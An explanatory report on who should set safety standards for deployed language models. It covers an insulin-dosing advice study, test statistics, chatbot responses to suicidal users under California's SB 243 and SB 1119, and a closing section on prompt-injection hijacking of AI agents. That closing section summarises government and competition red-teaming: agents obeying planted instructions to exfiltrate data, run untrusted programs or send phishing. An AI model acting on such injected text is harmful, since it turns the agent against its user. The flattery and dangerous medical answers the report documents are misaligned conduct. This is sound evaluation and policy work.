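# Who should write safety standards for deployed large language models

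## From a documented failure to a binding requirement

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to what a user types. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build these models, and many more organisations use them in chatbots, medical apps, customer service and software that acts on a user's behalf. A safety standard is a published document that sets requirements, tests or practices for these systems. Most are voluntary, so a company has to follow one only if a law, a contract or a regulator makes it binding. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should write these standards and who should make them binding.

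A standard of this kind usually starts from a documented failure. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a recent one in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*. They tested four models and two consumer chatbots with simulated questions in which the caregiver of a child with type 1 diabetes gives a high blood-sugar reading and asks what to do right away. They counted a reply as a potential safety failure if it advised an immediate dose of insulin without an adequate warning that an earlier dose might still be working, because overlapping doses can drive a child's blood sugar dangerously low. On the simplest version of the question, the failure rate ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT app. Healey and colleagues want patient-facing systems to check for recent insulin before suggesting a dose, but they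 cannot require any company to do this.

### The organisations involved

Independent researchers at universities, hospitals and nonprofits choose what to test and can publish what they find, but they depend on companies for access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, because researchers risked both by doing this work. Access is still a problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers withholding details of their models from outside evaluators and giving them very little time.

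Standards bodies write standards through committees of experts. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN-CENELEC and ETSI do it in Europe. They choose their verbs carefully. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An inspector cannot enforce a recommendation marked by "should". Standards bodies also cannot make anyone adopt their standards, and many charge for copies.

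The documents differ in what they govern. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who assesses risks, who signs off a release and what records they keep. A performance standard covers what the product does and includes a test. The difference matters because a company can run an exemplary management system and still sell a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) adds standards for operation after release, such as monitoring and age checks, and standards for labels and marketing claims.

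A testing institute is a government body that evaluates models and publishes methods but cannot regulate. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, presents practices for voluntary adoption and acknowledges that consistent ones "are only beginning to emerge".

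Legislatures can compel compliance, but they tend to write in general terms. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no number. A regulator is a public authority with legal power to fill in the details of such a law and enforce it. It can demand information, order changes and impose penalties. Regulators often lack money and staff, and the industries they oversee often influence them heavily, as the training organisation BlueDot Impact noted in a 2023 primer.

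Auditors check a company or a system against requirements that somebody else wrote, while accreditors check that the auditors are competent and formally recognise them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting people who evaluate AI systems exist yet.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

The most direct route is citation in a law. In the EU, authorities presume that a company meets the matching legal requirements if it follows a standard the European Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the Official Journal. This is called a presumption of conformity. American states have tried weaker versions. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a Texas law that gives companies a legal defence if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing risks,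 or with a comparable framework. California requires developers of the most advanced models only to disclose whether and how far they use recognised standards.

A legislature can give a document legal weight and later remove it, as Colorado's did with the NIST framework. Under the state's original AI Act, organisations using AI for consequential decisions could show "reasonable care" by running a risk-management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The replacement law drops the duty of care, the programme and the associated defences, according to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

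Procurement can make a requirement binding without an AI statute, because a large buyer can write its terms into the contract. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government, proposed a clause for contracts in which a language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that the clause's requirements would flow down the whole supply chain and so reach model developers who never signed the main contract. Private buyers can do the same on a smaller scale.

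American courts decide negligence cases by asking whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side can offer a standard as evidence. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning. Carrying radios was not yet customary in the trade, but Judge Learned Hand still found the owners negligent, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported technology cases and found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and rarely treat a breach as enough by itself. Fryc suggests that following NIST or ISO standards can be decisive in most strict-liability cases, where a plaintiff need not show carelessness. Hurwitz and Lu's survey is fairly small, but its findings are hard to reconcile with that suggestion, and they also note that courts have so far adopted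 few AI standards. A company that follows a standard can use its compliance as evidence, but probably can't rely on it to avoid liability.

### The steps, with an invented example

Suppose researchers report that a medical chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Several things have to happen before that report leads to a binding rule.

Someone else has to reproduce the failure. Language models are partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this for refusals of harmful requests by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For about 7.5% of prompts, the verdict from a single run differed from the majority verdict over 20 runs, and the paper recommends at least three runs per prompt. Bisconti and Galisai sensibly conclude that standards should expect a second laboratory to be able to obtain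 roughly the same failure rate, but not the same words.

The next step is to judge the failure's severity, on which experts disagree. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians reviewed drug recommendations that several now outdated models had made for seven patient cases. For GPT-3.5, at least one clinician reported a life-threatening error in every case, but only 19 of the 49 assessments contained such a report. Whoever writes the standard must say whether one clinician's judgment is enough to classify an error as life-threatening.

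The failure then has to be defined so that people can count it, and the wording of the definition matters. Under Healey and colleagues' definition, a warning about stacking doses did not count as adequate if it concerned only insulin still active after the newly recommended dose. A poorly chosen measure can also give a useless system a high score. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin-cancer detector that always answers "no melanoma" and scores very high accuracy because melanoma is rare. Similarly, the dosage chatbot could avoid ever giving a dangerous dose by refusing every question about doses, so the standard probably needs a second measure for helpful answers.

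A threshold turns the measure into a requirement. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that an authority should first set an acceptable probability of failure, which is a value judgement, and that statisticians should check only afterwards whether a system meets it. In aviation, for example, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. Levy and Perl find no comparable number in any major AI framework. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that a general AI standard could contain one, because a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in diagnosis. They would leave thresholds to sector-specific standards. Suppose the invented medical standard allows at most 1% dangerous answers, shown with 95% confidence.

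The next step is to choose a test method, which involves a trade-off. Two laboratories can easily run a fixed list of prompts identically, but testers who adapt their questions can learn far more from each attempt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt to draw out harm is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers from a fixed benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand harm. But a procedure that depends on the tester's skill is hard to specify well enough for an independent laboratory to get the same result.

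A requirement also needs someone responsible for meeting it. The provider builds the model or system and the deployer puts it to use. Under the EU AI Act, the main obligations for high-risk systems fall on providers, while deployers must follow the instructions and monitor performance. Contractors argued for separating these roles in response to the American procurement clause. *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from the contractors' association CGP, objects that most of its members only integrate or use a model and cannot answer for what they do not control. The dosage case shows that the division is not always clear. The model provider could train the model to ask about earlier doses, but the hospital deploying it could equally well require that information on the screen before the patient asks anything.

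The company, an outside auditor or a regulator may check compliance. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may assess themselves if they keep extensive technical documentation. Finally, the standard needs a date or event that triggers revision, because new failures will appear and some old tests will no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones.

### What 299 clean answers establish

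If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The standard's writers want a chatbot just at the limit, with *p* = 0.01, to pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, so they need the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. The value is slightly above 0.05 with 298 trials and 0.0495 with 299, so the chatbot must answer 299 test questions without one dangerous dose. Kaur arrives at the same figure. Dividing three by the failure rate one wants to rule out gives approximately the number of trials needed.

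The 95% means that a chatbot at or above the 1% limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% chance that this particular chatbot is safe. A small sample leaves much more uncertainty. In *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, reviewers found no major error in ChatGPT's 20 first-round answers, but by the same formula, the true error rate could still be nearly 14%.

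These statistics are standard and undisputed, but a chatbot that answers 100,000 dosage questions a month could meet the 1% limit and still give close to 1,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the number of clean trials required to 2,995, and lowering it to 0.01% raises the number to 29,956. The method is of little use for very rare harms. Kaur estimates that even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result carries little information about harms rarer than roughly 14 in a million.

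A strict test also fails good products. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. The standard could instead permit one failure in 473 trials. This gives the same protection against a chatbot at the limit and is more likely to pass one below it, but it requires more trials. The standard should also have a rule on retakes. If a company can repeat the test with fresh prompts until it passes, a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a more than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

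The choice of prompts can matter more than any of this. When Healey and colleagues' simulated caregivers mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose, failures became very rare in all four models. If those failures vanished entirely, a test in which only 2% of caregivers left that information out would give Claude Opus 5.5 a failure rate of about 0.7%, within the 1% limit, even though it failed 34.2% of the time on the plain question. The right mix of prompts depends on what frightened parents actually type, but the study used synthetic questions. The trials must also be independent, and 299 rewordings of ten questions are not. In NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, CAISI's statisticians distinguish a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A medical standard concerns the second, but test reports often give one score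 without specifying which accuracy it measures.

The answers also have to be graded. Healey and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.5, and checked a sample of its grades against a human annotator's. Agreement was very high on whether a reply was a potential safety failure (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but lower on whether a warning was adequate (0.74). If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, the probability that a chatbot at the limit passes rises from 5% to about 9%.

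When the provider updates the model, the 299 answers strictly describe only the old version. Kalkar and colleagues want a fresh review after each update. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating the full evaluation every time may cost too much, and propose that the provider specify in advance which changes require it. A lenient rule leaves patients exposed to an untested model, but a strict one delays updates, including those that repair dangerous answers.

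Evidence can inform each of these choices, for example by showing how often caregivers omit the last dose or how often graders err. But it cannot establish whether 1,000 dangerous answers a month is tolerable, or how much inconvenience to companies is justified to prevent an overdose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call such choices "techno-normative" because they look like engineering settings but also distribute harm among people. Whoever makes them decides what risk the public should accept.

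### Three answers to "who should decide?"

One answer is a committee of experts working by consensus. Its advocates argue that a law is too general to test against. Bisconti and Galisai add that if every provider invents its own proof of safety, every assessor has to start afresh and nobody can compare the results. People who build and test systems are the most likely to know which measurements two laboratories can repeat, and a text that competitors, customers and academics have all accepted has a fair chance of being used. A committee would have more difficulty setting the 1% threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards committees usually avoid hard value questions, and they expect the coming accuracy standard to leave thresholds to providers. If a committee did choose the number, it would face the complaint recorded in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space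 for the EU AI Act* (2025) that many people see standards development as lacking democratic legitimacy.

Others find that complaint decisive and would give the choice to a public agency. A dosage limit exposes patients to a risk they had no part in setting, and an agency answers for the limit to a legislature, to the courts and indirectly to those patients. It can also compel a company to hand over information, which a committee can only request. Security is another argument for a public body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view of Stein and colleagues that public auditors with security clearances should carry out evaluations of critical risks that require looking inside a model. But an agency may lack the expertise. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with new models. An agency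 that cannot judge a test itself may end up relying on the companies' judgment.

The remaining answer leaves most of the work to private organisations, with companies setting detailed requirements and outside auditors checking them. These organisations already have the knowledge and can change a test in weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that spreading the work over many firms keeps any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would go further and let licensed private bodies compete to write standards and tests, in the hope that competition uncovers better methods than a legislature could prescribe. Both proposals give government a limited role, setting baseline standards in the first and granting and reviewing licences in the second. The standing objection is that developers currently choose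 and pay their evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, when a bank refused a top rating by one agency could go to another. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, worried that companies apply even their own practices inconsistently. Meta, for example, disclosed the pre-training data for its first Llama model but not for Llama 2.

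## Chatbots and suicidal users: researchers' tests and California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed that October, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A similar law took effect in New York a month later. California's legislators wrote the requirement themselves and cited no technical standard. Researchers were already testing how chatbots respond to suicidal users and have continued since, so readers can compare what the law requires with what chatbots do.

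### What the researchers tested

In August 2025, Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, and ten colleagues published a study in the journal *Psychiatric Services* of how three chatbots answer questions about suicide. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes the design. The team wrote 30 questions, and 13 mental health clinicians rated each on a five-point scale for the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The team used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels, from very low (which state has the highest suicide rate) to very high (requests for instructions). They then put each question to each chatbot 100 times and coded the 9,000 replies as direct or indirect.

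All three chatbots refused every very-high-risk question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, while Gemini answered only 25% of the time. Their responses were much less consistent at the middle levels. ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT answered low-risk questions slightly less often, 73% of the time, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). For instance, it often declined to suggest online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found a similar pattern across four studies and rated McBain's the most methodologically robust.

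A direct answer is only a proxy for harm, since a nursing student might ask the same question about poisons as a person in danger. The clinicians were also a small convenience sample. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, the team tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro through cloud services in October 2024. The results therefore don't reflect any protections the companies had added to their own apps.

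The most serious limitation of McBain's study is that each question was asked on its own. In a long conversation, something a user wrote an hour earlier can make a harmless-looking question alarming, and a chatbot that refuses at first may comply later. The study could not detect either problem. Other researchers have still adopted the questions. *Beyond Simulations* reran all 30 on several GPT models and a mental-health chatbot called Ash, with a language model as the judge. The list is becoming a shared test, although no standards body has approved it.

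In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in September 2026, using 2,550 scripted, multi-turn conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a statement adapted from a standard clinical scale, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended a crisis line, a clinician or any other human help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

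Every chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten. In all five product lines for which Nepal and colleagues tested two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

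It isn't obvious which of these chatbots behaved best. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the subject changed, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Chatbots that stopped repeating the referral sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. Of the replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was keeping the user from seeking it, a question that suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to ask. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so their measure can't yet be used to pass or fail a chatbot.

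Their simulated users also announced distress in the first line, which real people often don't do. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three community mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The same five warning signs appeared together in one message or scattered through a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. When the signs appeared together, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 met the standard the workers had set in 26–59% of conversations, but in only 3–6% when the signs were scattered. Two Claude models did better, at 68–97% and 59–87%. Other support workers might have set a different standard. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly.

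### What SB 243 requires

The law covers any system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health, and simple voice-activated speakers. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how a company advertises it, so a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT probably qualifies. The duties fall on the "operator", whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. A small company that builds a companion app on another company's model is therefore responsible for that app, and the model's provider is responsible only for chatbots it runs itself.

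California's law prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users, including adults, unless they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and operators must publish its details online.

Under California's law, if a reasonable person would mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, remind them of this and to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

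These duties took effect in January 2026, but annual reporting starts on July 1, 2027. Each year, the operator must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols it has for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The Office must post the data online. SB 243 names no agency to enforce these requirements. Instead, a person injured by a violation may sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

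Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its supporters over the changes, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't require them to report the results. They report the number of referrals, which is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if detection improves, or if the chatbot starts showing a hotline number to users who mention only a bad day.

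### Who decides what counts as evidence-based

SB 243 does not define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation", and it sets no acceptable rate of missed cases or false alarms. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson finds the same gap in other states' laws. Nearly a dozen states have recently passed laws of this kind. Several also use the phrase "evidence-based", while Connecticut's refers to "clinical best practices and expertise". Hanson knows of no universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings, and concludes that operators have to set their own protocols and hope regulators accept them.

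Hanson cites pilot studies in which chatbots missed passive statements, such as a user saying they had been wondering about death lately. That concern now needs some qualification, because every chatbot Nepal and colleagues tested responded to passive wishes to be dead with a referral. Peart and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty is now with distress that users reveal gradually. California's SB 243 probably does not cover those cases, because it requires a referral only when a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts.

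A rough calculation shows why the missing error rates matter. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Of every 100,000 users, a detector that caught 99% of these people and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 150 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. An operator could call that detector evidence-based, but it could say the same of one that raised half as many false alarms and missed a fifth of the people at risk. Which detector is better depends on what the operator does after flagging someone. Showing a hotline number to 1,000 people who don't need it does them very little harm, while alerting their parents could seriously harm some of them.

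SB 243 has the Office of Suicide Prevention receive reports and post data but gives it no power to write rules. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 1119, which the governor signed in September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, starting in July 2027. They must cite the public benchmarks they consulted and describe any tests of their own. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify doing nothing more. Operators still choose the tests and the passing score.

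*VERA-MH* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how safely chatbots handle suicide risk. AI developers, clinicians and suicide-prevention experts designed it together, and its corresponding author works at Spring Health, a company that sells mental health services. Neither California law mentions the benchmark. Nepal and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not specify what a chatbot should do when a user refuses a referral.

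SB 1119 restores the outside audits removed from SB 243, but only for children's safety. The first are due by January 2029. Operators with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including the makers of many dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032. The auditor must report whether the operator "has established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law, which is closer to checking a management system than to testing a product. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft under which the state's Attorney General would have written the audit rules and received every report. Under the final law, the Attorney General writes no audit rules, receives a summary of each report, and can obtain the full version only for cause.

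The new law is firmer about behaviour. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Some chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study came close to encouraging such reliance after a refusal. An operator that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide must either notify the parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the law lets them provide the crisis line connection instead.

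SB 1119 also appears to create a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors without setting a date, so by California's usual rule they lapse on January 1, 2027, but their replacements don't start until July 1.

### Lawsuits as a source of standards

Federal and state officials have used older consumer-protection powers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Companies must answer such orders, but the orders don't set requirements for the chatbots. Separately, 42 state attorneys general wrote to major developers, calling excessively agreeable and delusional replies "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users.

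Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide or hurt others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September and that the company faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies covering the whole industry, "not just one company".

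In principle, suits like these could produce an unwritten standard of care, as *The T.J. Hooper* did for radios on tugboats. Judges and juries often start from what an industry customarily does. Nepal and colleagues found that all 17 chatbots refer a user to outside help when that user first discloses suicidal thoughts, so a company whose chatbot failed to do so would have trouble calling its conduct reasonable. But no custom exists for what should follow a refusal. The two sides would have to rely on expert witnesses, who might disagree as the psychiatrists did over those 360 replies. Litigation can probably enforce the minimum that companies already meet, but it is much less likely to settle harder questions like this one.

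By October 2025, no court had answered the preliminary question of whether Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers AI-generated text. In a case against Character.AI, a judge declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits over teenagers' suicides, so those suits will not produce a ruling on what reasonable care would have been.

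Settlements can still change products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, and it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted costly restrictions has good reason to want its rivals to face them too, and OpenAI may have supported SB 1119 for the same reason. Lawsuits seem better at making companies willing to accept a written standard than at replacing one. McBain told 404 Media that public benchmarks would let companies point to their results, but added, "I don't think self-regulation is a good recipe."

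### What moved the legislators

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October, the same month McBain's team ran its tests. California's bill was introduced on January 30, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025). By May, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee already described the bill's suicide protocol and hotline referral. McBain's paper came out on August 26, so it could not have prompted either provision.

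On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that spring, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The suit came in the last weeks of the legislative session, too late to shape SB 243's main duty, though it may have won the bill votes. Its influence is much clearer on the second law, SB 1119, whose official short title is "Adam's Law". A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding her son's picture at an event for the new laws, seated between two of the bill's coauthors. A 2026 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee also cites "several high-profile incidents" of self-harm and suicide as a reason to act.

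Deaths, and the lawsuits that made them public, seem to have done more than research to bring the subject before the legislature. Press coverage must have helped by making the deaths more widely known, but the record doesn't show how much of the effect came from the coverage and how much from the deaths themselves. Research had more influence on the details. The Assembly committee cited a Stanford study that found chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures against excessive flattery of children.

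The legislature moved quickly compared with science or litigation. SB 243 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, while McBain's team took about ten to get from its tests to publication. Checking compliance will take far longer. The first reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention are due more than three years after Setzer's death, and the first outside audits are due almost five years after it.

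## Prompt injection in AI agents: from security research to NIST guidance

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending email, running code or buying things. Attackers can sometimes make an agent work for them instead of its user by putting text in something it will read, such as an email, a shared file or a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. US government testers documented it in January 2025, before most people had used an agent. Since then, NIST has requested comments, held listening sessions and published guidance, but it has not yet written a requirement that an agent could pass or fail.

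### Why the flaw is hard to remove

Many older computer attacks make a program treat data as a command. Programmers usually prevent them by keeping data and commands separate, so that a database, for instance, never executes what a customer types into the "name" box. Language models have no equivalent separation. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that an agent's software generally combines the developer's trusted instructions with emails, files and web pages in a single input.

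Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above anything it finds in a document. This makes attacks fail more often, but the model has only learned a tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because someone who asks it to deal with the requests in their inbox wants it to follow some of them.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prompt injection is a structural feature of AI agents, not a bug that engineers can fix. That may be too pessimistic about future designs, but companies that sell agents and security products say something similar about current ones. TPI's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of comments sent to NIST in March 2026, reports that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others want at least one safeguard that follows fixed rules and sits outside the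 model. For example, ordinary software could hold every payment until the user approves it, whatever the model has read. An attacker could still hijack the agent but could do less with it.

### The government's test in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, published its evaluation on January 17, 2025. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent received a legitimate task from its user and then encountered data containing a planted instruction to do something else. The testers counted the agent as hijacked if it completed the planted task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

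The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then devised new attacks aimed at this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and measuring them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though they were written for the workspace.

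Both measurements used the same model. A standard that tested only AgentDojo's published attacks would have recorded an 11% failure rate for an agent that a well-prepared attacker could hijack four times in five. A fixed list of attacks is also a weak standard because developers can train against it.

The institute also added planted tasks with more serious consequences. These were to download and run an untrusted program, send large amounts of the user's data to a stranger, or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting. The agent frequently complied with all three kinds.

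Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. The testers tried five planted tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had had a 57% chance of success each time, 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The average would be 80%, for instance, if four tasks eventually succeeded and the fifth never did. The risk would depend heavily on whether the fifth was the harmless email or the ransom, so a standard would need to set limits for each type of harm and specify how many attempts the tester gets.

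### The competition figures from 2026

Anthropic has long since replaced that version of Claude. More recent figures come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with the UK and US institutes and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The competition tested whether attackers could make an agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the final reply to the user.

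Participants hijacked the models 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants hijacked every model at least once. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the most capable models were not always the most resistant. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's security by its general ability.

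The fall from 81% to 0.5% does not measure progress, because the figures were calculated differently. The 2025 figure is the success rate of the best attack the testers could find, and a real attacker would also use the best one available. The competition's figures average over everything participants tried, including the many ideas that failed.

Even a rate of 0.5% is not very reassuring if attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 139 attempts. At 8.5%, the attacker would need only eight attempts for the same odds. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they might need fewer. The difference between the models still matters, because a monitoring system has many more chances to detect an attack in 139 attempts than in eight.

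Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Frequent repetition is probably the only way to keep such figures useful. Anthropic and Google have both released newer models since, and the 0.5% and 8.5% figures do not apply to them.

### Two weeks with six agents

Competitions measure how often a defined attack succeeds. Shapira and colleagues wanted to know what else could go wrong when agents deal with several people over multiple days. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with publicly available weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine and access to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own operating instructions.

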